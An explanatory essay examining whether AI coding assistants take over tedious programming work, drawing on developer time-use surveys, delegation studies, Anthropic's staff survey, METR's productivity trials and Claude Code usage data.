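# Will AI coding assistants take over tedious programming work and leave developers the interesting problems?

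## What is the claim, and what does a programmer's week consist of?

An AI coding assistant is any tool that uses a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text and code to produce more of both) to help people write, explain, test or change software. The first widely used one, GitHub's Copilot, appeared in 2021. Such tools now produce much of the code that professionals submit. In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, more than 15,000 professional developers estimated that AI agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright. The developers estimated that they had written about 38% with some AI help and about 27% by hand. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from bands such as 21 to 40%.

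How this changes the job of programming is in dispute. Many developers, and the companies that sell the tools, expect the assistants to take over the tedious parts and leave people the interesting ones. When GitHub launched an agent in May 2025 that could work on a task unattended, it said developers could hand over "time-consuming, but boring tasks" and "focus on the interesting work". In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said that "all the tedious work, Claude does it, and I get to be creative" (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). A month later he described the remaining work as deciding what to build, talking to users, thinking about large systems and working with colleagues (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*).

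Cherny has a product to sell, and Nolan points out that people in the industry have reasons to promote their own tools, but developers with less at stake say similar things. In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (June 2025), a developer who had shipped software since the mid-1990s argued that "most code on most projects is tedious" and that language models help developers reach the parts where judgement matters. The publisher Tim O'Reilly compares AI to compilers, which spared programmers from writing machine instructions, and operating systems, which spared them from writing drivers. He expects those who adopt AI to move up to "higher-level creativity" in the same way.

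Critics make two main objections. The first is that employers pay programmers largely for the dull work, so automating it may also eliminate their wages. The second is that the work will not divide so neatly between assistants and developers, because the assistants create dull work of their own, mostly checking, and may also take over the interesting parts.

Participants debated the claim in *Coding after coders*, a thread that angst (2026) started on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One recalled that most of the job had been tedious and would gladly have handed that part over. Another answered: "We are paid to do the tedious stuff because it is tedious". In *What do coders do after AI?*, the software entrepreneur Anil Dash (2026) says that language models take the drudgery out of coding and leave people the "soulful" parts, but also that the standardised business code these tools now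 produce in bulk is the ordinary working coder's livelihood. IBM, which sells a coding assistant, makes the same promise about drudgery in *How AI is improving developer experience*, but also reports that the bottleneck has moved to checking what the AI wrote.

### Four links

The claim joins four predictions, and all of them have to hold for it to be true:

1. AI does the tedious tasks.
2. It leaves the interesting ones to people.
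3. The time saved goes to interesting work.
4. Employers go on paying people for that work.

The sections below test these links in order, since an earlier one can hold while a later one fails. An assistant might write every test in a project, while the developer spends the free afternoon reviewing the assistant's changes or sitting in meetings. Or the afternoon might go to design work, until the employer realizes it needs only half as many designers. The links also need different kinds of evidence. A timed trial can show that a tool writes routine code faster, but not how it affects wages, and a rise in wages would not show whether the work had become more absorbing.

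### How the tools changed

"AI" in this debate has meant several things since 2021. Ryan Salva, a Google director who earlier led the Copilot team at GitHub, described the sequence to Communications of the ACM. The first tools offered predictive text, showing a grey suggestion for what might come next as the developer typed, which the developer could accept, change or ignore. Developers could then hold a conversation with the tool, asking what a piece of code did or how to improve it. After that, they began to describe a change in plain English and let the model make it across several files, and most recently the tools have become agents.

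A coding agent is an assistant that carries out a whole task by itself, editing files and running programs, and then reports back. To use the one GitHub launched in 2025, a person assigns it an issue, which is a written description of a fault or a wanted change. The agent starts its own computer in the cloud, copies the project onto it, searches for the relevant code and begins to edit. It puts its work into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared program. When it has finished, it notifies the person, who reads the change, comments on it and either sends it back or accepts it. Reading and approving a change in this way is called code review. In an open-source project, where anyone may read the code and propose changes, code review falls to the maintainers, who are responsible for the project and also answer requests. GitHub does not let the developer who assigned the task approve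 the result, so if a project requires a review, somebody else has to do it.

Coding agents spread quickly. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI followed with Codex. By the end of that year, according to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, such agents could work on long problems by dividing them among several sub-agents. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents used AI agents daily at work in April 2026, up from 14% in the 2025 survey. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites OpenAI's June 2026 report of more than five million weekly Codex users and a similar estimate for Claude Code.

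Each generation of tools changed what was left for the person to do. Someone using predictive text still decides every step and saves mainly typing. Someone using a chat window saves searching, but has to fit the answer into the program. A developer using an agent writes the request and judges the result, while the agent does much of the work in between. A 2022 trial of predictive text is therefore weak evidence about the work of a developer with a dozen pull requests to review.

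The tools' faults change too. Early users often complained that the models called functions that did not exist. *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* regards that as more or less solved for anyone using an agent, because the agent compiles the program, sees the error and tries again. The essay told readers in June 2025 that if they had tried and failed with these tools six months earlier, they had not been doing what serious users now did. Descriptions of the tools' limits have gone out of date just as quickly. In May 2025 GitHub recommended its agent for tasks of low to medium complexity in projects that already had good tests. By January 2026 Cherny had written no code by hand for two months and had submitted 27 pull requests in one day. The direction is clear enough, although Cherny is an extreme case. An Anthropic spokesperson put the AI-written share of the company's code at 70% to 90%.

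Developers have also adopted agents at different speeds. In the JetBrains survey, about 22% of developers left more than 80% of their code to agents, while those who worked mainly in C and C++ still wrote 38% of theirs by hand on average. About a third of developers in East Asia left more than 80% to agents, compared with about 16% in Europe. An average for "developers who use AI" in 2026 therefore combines people doing quite different jobs.

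### Tedious work and routine work

Supporters of the claim often use "tedious" and "routine" interchangeably. "Tedious" describes a developer's reaction to work they find dull, while "routine" describes a task whose steps are predictable and easy to specify. The two often overlap. Boilerplate, the standard code that programmers repeat with small changes from one program to the next, is routine, and few people enjoy it.

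But routine work can also be enjoyable. In *The nature of the job*, Millspaugh (2025) describes testing a sign-up page and needing a few lines of code to pick the confirmation link out of an email. The job was trivial for a language model, and Millspaugh let the model do it, but admits to liking that sort of work, which involves choosing among several approaches, looking up a half-remembered command and getting it to work.

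Setting up a development environment, by contrast, is dull, and it is hard to specify in advance because so much can go wrong. Before developers can change a program, they have to get it running on their own machine, which means installing the other software it relies on, obtaining access keys and copying the latest code. A Microsoft developer called this "involved, time consuming, and brittle".

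The claim is about tedious tasks, but the tasks that are easy to automate are more likely to be the routine ones. Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers for *The AI-Native Developer* and concluded that the tasks developers find tedious are not necessarily the ones they trust AI to handle. Developers also disagree about what is dull. In the Hacker News thread, one found typing code "pretty dull" and loved designing systems. Another, asked which tasks they would rather just have done, named laundry, dishes and cooking, and said that building software was not on the list. An assistant that writes code could relieve the first developer of dull work but take away work the second wants to do.

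### The working week

The fullest account of how developers spend their time, and how they would like to, is *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 12 Microsoft developers to draw up a list of sixteen activities. In June and July 2024 they invited 6,000 randomly chosen developers on the company's teams in India and the United States to take a survey, and 484 (8%) completed it. Respondents reported how many hours they had spent on each activity over the last five working days, and what share of their ideal week it would take up.

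| Activity | Share of the actual week | What developers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and meetings | about 12% | less |
| Coding new features | about 11% | more, about 20% |
| Debugging | about 9% | less |
| Designing new systems | about 6% | more, about 15% |
| Code review | about 5% | more |

The rest of the week went to many smaller tasks, including tests, documentation, security rules, customer support and setting up machines. Choudhuri and colleagues give somewhat higher figures from the same survey: 14% for coding, 13% for meetings, 11% each for security and debugging, 9% for design and 6% for code review. Their figures are probably higher because they are averages, which a few people with very lopsided weeks pull upwards, while Kumar and colleagues took theirs from a box plot, which shows the median. By either measure, writing new code took a seventh of the week or less.

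Kumar and colleagues then compared the gap between developers' actual and ideal weeks with how satisfied they had felt. The average difference between the time an activity took and the time the developer wanted to give it was 4.73 percentage points for the very satisfied and 10.37 for the very dissatisfied. The researchers also measured how similarly the two weeks ranked activities by time, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The very satisfied scored 0.59 and the very dissatisfied 0.10. Feeling productive was also associated with a smaller gap, though less strongly. The average difference was 5.3 points for those who felt very productive and 7.5 for those who felt very unproductive.

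Developers were less satisfied when environment set-up, code review, security work or meetings took more of the week than they wanted, but more satisfied when documentation, learning or tidying up old code did. Extra time on coding or design was also associated with higher satisfaction, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Developers as a group wanted slightly more code review, yet those who had more than they wanted were less satisfied. Coding agents increase the amount of code review developers have to do.

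None of this shows that closing the gap would make people happier. Someone who likes the job may describe an ideal week that resembles the real one, and a bad week can make the answers to both questions more negative. All the respondents worked for one company, Microsoft, and more than nine in ten of those invited did not reply. People also misremember how they spent their hours. The survey ran during a security push at the company, which may have increased the time spent on security work, though Kumar and colleagues sent out invitations in batches over a month to reduce the effect. It dates from mid-2024, before Claude Code or GitHub's agent existed.

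Newer figures are less thorough. Microsoft wrote in 2026 that developers across the industry spend roughly 15% of their day on new code, or 25% to 30% including testing and debugging. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers put writing code at 29% of the week, meetings at 17%, debugging at 14% and running tests at 10%, but the sample is too small for these figures to be more than suggestive.

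Much of the variation in estimates of coding time comes from how studies define coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares studies in which coding takes 11% of the week (the Time Warp survey) or 16% (surveys by the research firm IDC and the software company Atlassian) with others in which it takes more than 60%, because they count debugging, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and other related work as coding. A claim that AI has taken over "coding" is therefore unclear without a definition.

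By the narrow figure, writing new code takes 11% to 16% of a forty-hour week, or about four and a half to six and a half hours. Older assistants that only wrote new code could free no more time than that, and they would be cutting into an activity that Microsoft's developers wanted nearly twice as much of. Some of those hours were surely dull, and the developers may have wanted only more of the interesting coding. But these assistants could not reduce the meetings, security rules and support requests, which the developers did want less of. Agents can help with more of the week. GitHub's agent extends tests and updates documentation, and Cherny has Claude message teammates who have not filled in their shared spreadsheets, a chore close to the task management that the Microsoft developers also wanted less of.

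## Which programming tasks do developers find tedious?

Surveys since 2023 have asked developers which parts of their work they would like AI to take on. Tests and documentation have consistently ranked near the top and new features near the bottom. It is less clear whether developers find tests and documentation tedious, because they disagree about what is dull and sometimes want to keep work they dislike.

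### Tests and documentation first

Khemka and Houck's *Toward Effective AI Support for Developers* reports a survey of US staff in Microsoft's cloud and AI division in April 2023, two years before GitHub launched its agent. The survey drew 791 responses from 3,000 invitations. Respondents could pick, from a list of 17 kinds of work, up to three that they would be most excited to have AI help with. Generating tests, which check whether other code behaves as it should, was picked by 44%. Another 42% picked checking code for defects, vulnerabilities and possible optimisations, 37% picked writing documentation, and 31% picked finding the root causes of bugs and incidents. Only 25% picked writing or refactoring code. Newly hired and long-serving developers made similar choices.

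The comments show why tests ranked so high. One respondent called unit testing "a monotonous process", and another said that most testing code was regular and predictable, yet took about as long to write as the feature it tested. On documentation, one respondent said that developers hate having no documents to explain the code but also hate writing them.

Developers may want help with a task such as root-cause analysis because it is difficult, not because it is tedious. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) summarises a survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues that asked 481 programmers directly about enjoyment. It covered five activities: implementing new features, writing tests, sorting through bugs, refactoring, and writing text such as documentation. Respondents enjoyed writing tests and text least and most wanted to delegate them. They enjoyed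 implementing new features most and were least willing to delegate it. For all five activities, people who enjoyed the work less were more willing to delegate it, and the correlation was statistically significant for four.

In the 2026 field study *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, 22 participants chose from a list of their duties. Tests also came first there, followed by root-cause analysis. Nobody chose managing policies or obtaining permissions, and participants showed no interest in AI help with security-critical work.

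### Why developers want help with some tasks and not others

These surveys rank tasks but say little about the reasons. Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *AI Where It Matters*, tried to explain the ranking. In July 2025 they emailed 8,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and received 1,193 responses, of which they kept 860 after removing incomplete and careless ones and those from people who had never used AI tools. Each respondent picked the two or three areas that best described their job and rated the tasks in them, on a five-point scale, for four qualities:

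- **Value:** how much the task matters to the project, to other people or to the developer's own goals.
- **Identity:** how far it reflects the developer's interests, expertise and sense of who they are professionally.
- **Accountability:** how responsible they feel for the result, including the blame if it goes wrong.
- **Demands:** how much mental effort it takes.

Respondents also reported how open they were to AI support for each task and how often they already used it. Nobody asked them whether a task was tedious. The nearest substitute is how strongly they identified with a task, because people tend to be motivated by tasks that fit their interests and to feel ownership of them. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed that they identified with each task, and the share who found it demanding.

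| Task | Identified with it | Found it demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 97% | 77% |
| Learning | 94% | 81% |
| Designing systems | 91% | 91% |
| Code review | 77% | 74% |
| Debugging | 73% | 86% |
| Mentoring | 70% | 67% |
| Testing | 59% | 87% |
| Refactoring and maintenance | 57% | 76% |
| Setting up environments | 42% | 72% |
| Customer support | 41% | 84% |
| Communicating with stakeholders | 35% | 68% |
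| Documentation | 31% | 79% |

Documentation comes last, as the earlier surveys suggested it would, but almost a third of the people who rated it still identified with it. More surprisingly, most of those who rated testing in 2025 saw it as part of who they were, even though developers had put it at the top of the list for AI help in 2023. This may be partly because people rated only the areas that best described their own work, and those who chose quality and risk probably care more about testing than the average developer.

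The tasks developers disliked were not easy either. More developers found customer support demanding than found coding demanding, so an assistant that took over those tasks would remove some demanding work too.

Choudhuri and colleagues then estimated how each rating related to openness and use when the other ratings stayed the same. They used 10,449 observations, each containing one developer's answers about one task. The figures below are in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers are. For example, 0.12 means that when a developer's rating was one standard deviation higher, openness to AI was 0.12 standard deviations higher.

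| Factor | Openness to AI support | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Identity | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Accountability | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Demands | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Experience with AI tools | +0.19 | +0.41 |
| Experience in software engineering | no clear effect | −0.09 |

Identity was the only one of the four ratings with opposite links to openness to AI and use of it. Developers were less open to AI on tasks they identified with, but reported using it more on them. Choudhuri and colleagues explain this by saying that developers guard their ownership of such work while using AI to get better at it, for example when learning or researching. Another possible explanation is that people spend more time on work they identify with, which would raise their reported use because the survey asked how often they used AI.

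The ratings all had modest effects. Experience with AI tools predicted openness and use better than anything about the task did. The ratings and the two kinds of experience together accounted for a quarter of the variation in the answers, and adding differences between individual developers and between types of task brought this to nearly half. The answers therefore depend a good deal on who gives them, whatever the task. Because each developer answered only once, the results cannot show whether seeing a task differently would change what a developer wants from AI.

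A statistical analysis sorted the 20 tasks into three groups with similar ratings. The largest group, core work, included coding, debugging, testing, code review, system design, security and learning. Developers considered these tasks important and demanding, and they wanted a lot of AI support with most of them while still making the decisions themselves. One respondent was happy to have AI write boilerplate and test cases, "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write". Another wanted AI to leave them "the fun [parts]". Developers wanted less help with system design and requirements, where they thought AI lacked the necessary context.

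A much smaller group contained only two tasks, mentoring and building AI features into products. Developers identified strongly with both and saw little need for AI in either. Those who objected to AI mentors said a new colleague needs to build relationships with the team, and one pointed out that mentoring teaches the mentor too.

Developers identified least with the remaining group, operations and coordination. Much of it is toil, the repetitive manual work that keeps software running without improving it, such as maintaining environments, monitoring services and updating documentation. Developers wanted AI to take this on but had not yet handed over much of it, because they did not trust the tools to be reliable. The group also included planning, customer support and communicating with stakeholders, where they mostly wanted AI to stay in the background, summarising meetings or drafting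 updates. Respondents said dealing with people took empathy and trust. Only 35% identified with stakeholder communication, fewer than with any other task except documentation, but developers still wanted to keep it.

### Bounded delegation

The survey also asked developers, in open questions about each area of work, where they wanted AI to play the biggest role, and what they did not want it to handle and why. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) used the answers to describe 22 systems that developers wanted built. Three language models from different companies proposed themes, and two researchers checked these against the responses. The models then sorted every answer under the approved themes, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

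In a survey of Microsoft developers, the most common request about development was for help with technical debt, the maintenance that piles up in old code, such as moving to a new version of a framework or renaming a function everywhere it appears. Half of the 353 developers who wrote substantial answers about development asked for this, and one described refactoring as "almost always tedious and well-defined". Of the 157 who answered about documentation, communication and learning, 46% wanted a system that detected when documents no longer matched the code. Of the 155 who answered about quality and risk, 45% wanted a system that wrote tests for each change. Of the 101 who answered about operations, 41% wanted a system that gathered the relevant records when a service failed. These percentages exclude the many respondents who wrote little or nothing, so they may not hold for all Microsoft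 developers.

Developers attached conditions to all 22 systems. They wanted refactoring done in small, readable changes, and they did not want an assistant to add new classes and files without asking. They would let a design assistant lay out several architectures but not choose between them, and a review assistant point out faults but not approve the change. They wanted messages to customers to remain drafts until a person sent them.

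Choudhuri and colleagues call this pattern "bounded delegation". Developers wanted AI to take on the assembly work around their craft, but not the craft itself. Weak tools explain part of the boundary, as respondents complained that AI misunderstood the context and gave wrong answers confidently. The researchers accept that this part may shift as models improve. They argue that the rest will not, because developers drew the line even around tasks they admitted AI could plausibly do. Developers kept those tasks because they were accountable for the result and wanted the work to be theirs. The researchers link this to Hackman and Oldham's older theory of job design, in which people find work meaningful partly because they can see a whole piece of it through and control how they do it.

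The evidence that this part of the boundary will last is weak. Respondents answered only once, in July 2025, so the survey cannot show what they would say after using a better tool for a year. Asking people what they do not want AI to handle also encourages them to name something. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they collected stated preferences, which may not match what developers later do.

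Almost everyone who rated coding in the 2025 Microsoft survey identified with it, but by 2026 the professionals in the JetBrains survey estimated that agents had written nearly half of their code outright. The surveys had different respondents, but the contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers will keep writing code for themselves. It fits better with the idea that they will keep deciding what the code should do.

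A follow-up by some of the same researchers points the same way. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, analysed the written answers of 448 Microsoft developers, apparently from the same survey, and placed each on a scale of AI autonomy:

1. AI has no role.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, which takes effect only once the developer approves it.
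4. AI decides and acts unless the developer steps in.
5. AI decides and acts alone.

Most developers accepted the third level, in which AI produces the work and a person approves it. The more a developer identified with a task, the less likely they were to let AI make decisions about it. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. When a task took more mental effort, developers were more willing to let AI make decisions.

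That last result counts against the claim that assistants will take the dull work and leave the interesting problems. Developers hand over work that tires them as well as work that bores them, and the most demanding tasks in the 2025 ratings included system design, performance optimisation and research.

### Disagreement about what is tedious

Developers differ a great deal in which tasks they find tedious. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who used coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked how independently they let the agents work on different activities. The answers varied much more between developers than between activities. However, trust and habit affect these choices as well as boredom, and the sample, recruited through social media and a paid survey site, does not represent developers in general.

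Developers disagree most about writing code, both on Hacker News and in surveys. A respondent to Khemka and Houck's survey wanted to describe a program aloud and have AI write it, so that the job would be about creativity and "NOT limited by how fast I can type". A respondent to the 2025 Microsoft survey said of writing code, "That's the part I enjoy and is the core of my work".

Developers disagree almost as much about debugging. Those at Microsoft wanted to spend less of their week on it, and it ranked high among the tasks they wanted AI to help with. But Mali and colleagues cite research in which developers found fixing bugs more satisfying than their work in general and wanted to stay involved when a tool made the repair. These findings can both be true because debugging involves several kinds of work. According to *To Copilot and Beyond*, developers spend much of their debugging time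 finding the right logs and working out which recent change caused the fault, before they can test any theory. One respondent called this "logistics" and wanted AI to do it, and another looked forward to judging whether the AI's diagnosis was right.

Other tasks split in the same way. Many respondents wanted AI to turn a finished design into a list of jobs and a schedule, but wanted to do the designing themselves. A survey that asks whether people enjoy "debugging" or "design" combines these parts into one answer, which may be one reason the answers conflict.

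Interesting work can be unpleasant too. Mali and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 developers in which the most frequent causes of unhappiness were getting stuck on a problem, time pressure and bad code. Mundane or repetitive tasks ranked lower in the top ten. A developer who spends less time on boilerplate and more on hard problems may well get stuck more often.

Some developers also choose to keep work they may find dull because they think it teaches them and keeps them competent. Respondents to the 2025 survey worried about losing the chance to learn by doing, and about operations engineers no longer understanding the systems they run. One wrote that "AI should not replace tasks that allow us to become better engineers".

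Boris Cherny presents it as good news that assistants would still leave developers the work of talking to users and working with colleagues. *“Code was never the hard part” is an insult to all programmers*, a programmer's blog post, replies that very few programmers want to talk to stakeholders, let alone customers. It describes writing good code as a craft that takes patience and experience, and says that many programmers now feel they are losing their professional identity. The post generalises from people its author knows, but the 2025 ratings give it some support, since only 35% of developers identified with stakeholder communication and 41% with customer support. The ratings fit less well with the post's wider argument, because system design scored 91%, so many programmers would be content with a job that consisted mainly of design.

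An assistant may therefore bring relief to one developer and loss to another, and no list of tedious tasks will hold for everyone. Preferences also don't show how the tools have changed the work. Mali and colleagues asked 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, to rate 26 statements twice between June and September 2026, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. Agreement with "I repeat the same type of programming task many times" averaged 3.2 out of 5 in both cases, and the two ratings were practically equal in a statistical test for equivalence. The sample is small, and respondents relied on memory for at least part of the comparison. The statement also doesn't specify a task, so some respondents may have exchanged one repetitive task for another.

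## Have AI assistants taken over the tedious tasks?

The tasks developers would like to hand over to AI assistants may differ from those they have handed over. Usage records show which tasks people give to assistants, and experiments show whether those tasks then take less time. Few studies of either kind record whether the developer found the task dull, and one that did comes from a company that sells an assistant.

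### Anthropic's own staff

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of its model, Claude. It also interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code that February and August. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%.

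Respondents also estimated that, on average, they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* contrasted this with work they would have enjoyed, so by their own account the other 56% was enjoyable. Together, the averages suggest that about a quarter of everything they did was unenjoyable work done with Claude, and about a third was enjoyable work done with Claude. The figures are rough because respondents chose from five broad bands, but staff were clearly not reserving Claude for dull tasks. Anthropic did not ask about work done without Claude, so the survey doesn't show how much dull work remained.

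Claude mostly helped with tasks and seldom took them over. More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work, the lowest range on the form. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only a quick look.

In the interviews, boredom was one of several reasons for handing over a task. Engineers also gave Claude tasks whose results were easy to check, self-contained parts of a project, throwaway code, and simple tasks in areas they did not know well. One said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. Another would probably not use Claude for a task that takes less than ten minutes, which would exclude many chores.

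The most common daily uses were debugging (55% of respondents), understanding existing code (42%) and implementing new features (37%). About 8.6% of the tasks in the transcripts were what staff call papercuts, small irritations that people usually put off fixing, such as badly structured code. Fixing them is tedious, but Claude probably didn't save people much of this work, since they had been leaving it undone. Work on new features, which programmers elsewhere had been least willing to delegate, rose from 14% of transcripts in February to 37% in August.

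Anthropic's staff had early access to new models and did not answer anonymously, so they may have been generous about their employer's product. The study's firmest figure is that engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day after the engineering department adopted Claude Code. This shows that output grew, but not that any particular task took less time.

Developers elsewhere describe similar benefits. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, reviewed 35 surveys from 2023 to 2025. The benefit respondents perceived most was higher productivity, from faster work on tedious, repetitive tasks and simple changes to existing code. Such surveys rely on respondents' own estimates of the time they saved, and experiments have shown that these estimates can be badly wrong.

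### An early experiment with predictive text

The largest experiment, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total. The trials began between September 2022 and autumn 2023, when Copilot was still a predictive-text tool. Each company gave randomly chosen developers access to it some weeks or months before the rest.

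Developers who took up Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week, though the data are compatible with a gain of about 6% to 46%. Gains ranged from 18% at Accenture to 54% at a manufacturer, but only Microsoft's 27% was statistically significant by itself. Microsoft's developers had been completing slightly less than one pull request a week, so their gain comes to about one more a month. Between 30% and 40% of developers in the trials did not try the tool.

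The number of pull requests can also rise because developers split their work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues argue that each company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. But they did not separate tedious pull requests from interesting ones, so the experiment shows only that the AI assistant helped developers get more done.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, avoided the counting problem by having developers define their tasks before it was decided whether they could use AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed real faults to fix and features to add in open-source projects they already worked on. The 246 tasks took two hours each on average. Developers forecast how long each task would take with and without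 AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, with the Claude models of early 2025.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted even larger savings, averaging 39% and 38%.

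Anthropic has suggested that its own staff may do better because they have learned which tasks to give Claude. Conditions such as large projects and unwritten background knowledge seemed to slow METR's developers, and Anthropic's engineers said they kept work for themselves in similar conditions. This may be part of the explanation, but METR's developers could also choose not to use AI when they did not expect it to help, and they were still slower. They had less practice, since only 44% had used Cursor before, but the developers with Cursor experience slowed down by a similar amount.

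The researchers also labelled what developers were doing in the screen recordings, about ten seconds at a time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the output and doing nothing visible on screen. So the assistants took over some typing and searching, but other activities used up the time.

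Time is also an incomplete measure of tedium. Some developers told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, and most kept using Cursor. The researchers considered whether developers were trading speed for ease and found the evidence unclear. If they were, an assistant could make a task less tedious but slower, and a trial that measured only time would show only the slowdown.

The trial tested AI where it was likely to be weakest. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. AI slowed the developers more on the tasks they knew best. The researchers thought AI might save a good deal of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to change the result.

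### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents were spreading. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
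|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both confidence intervals from the second trial include a slowdown, so the measurements alone do not prove that AI saved time. METR (2026) still believes that it did and that the true saving was larger than the estimate, because developers had kept some of the work best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it.

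Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others. If the developer submits all ten to the trial, the estimated time saving is 25%. If the developer holds back four of the five that AI speeds up, the estimate for the remaining six falls to about 8%. The coin toss still makes a fair comparison between the tasks in the trial, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work.

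Unfinished tasks probably biased the result in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Time was also harder to measure than before, because people using agents often worked on something else while they waited.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much the missing tasks mattered. AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. The overall saving rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those that had gained most. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large effect and does not offer 20% as a best guess.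 But 20% could still be too low, because the estimate uses the tasks people submitted to represent those they did not. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

METR paid developers $50 an hour for work they had chosen from their own projects, so a developer who withheld a task gave up that pay to avoid the risk of having to do it by hand. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer, which requires no such sacrifice. However, the pay was a third of what METR had offered in the first trial, so developers gave up less by withholding tasks.

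Developers may not have found these tasks dull before agents existed. They may simply have objected to spending 20 hours on something that could take two. Another participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Coding by hand may likewise have become tedious once there was a faster way to do it. If so, some of the tedious work that assistants now do became tedious because of them.

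### How people use agents in 2026

METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the gain in the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Value can rise less than speed if people use AI for quick jobs that matter little. METR's own staff, who knew how much the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, estimated smaller gains in value than any other group.

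METR also analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the same work without AI. The seven people appeared to work 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI. METR treats these figures as upper limits because they cover only tasks people thought worth giving to Claude, and because the model tended to overestimate how long people would have needed.

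Newer models save more time. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants tried to speed up a program for training a model. Those using Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two AI models on one task, so it does not measure the gain over working by hand, but it suggests that estimates from early 2026 are already out of date.

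Figures for the amount of code are larger but are weaker evidence about time. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this increase implies that researchers' output more than doubled, even after allowing for work other than coding, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The effect is smaller across ordinary companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms up to March 2026 and estimated that adopting coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. They found no significant rise in the number of tasks or projects the firms finished.

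Usage records are better evidence of which tasks people give to AI assistants. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each session from its transcript by the one activity that best described its purpose.

| Main purpose of the session | Share of sessions |
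|---|---|
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
| Building something new | 25% |
| Operating software, such as deploying or configuring it | 17% |
| Planning a change or exploring existing code | 14% |
| Analysing data or writing documents | 13% |
| Testing code or directing other agents | 5% |

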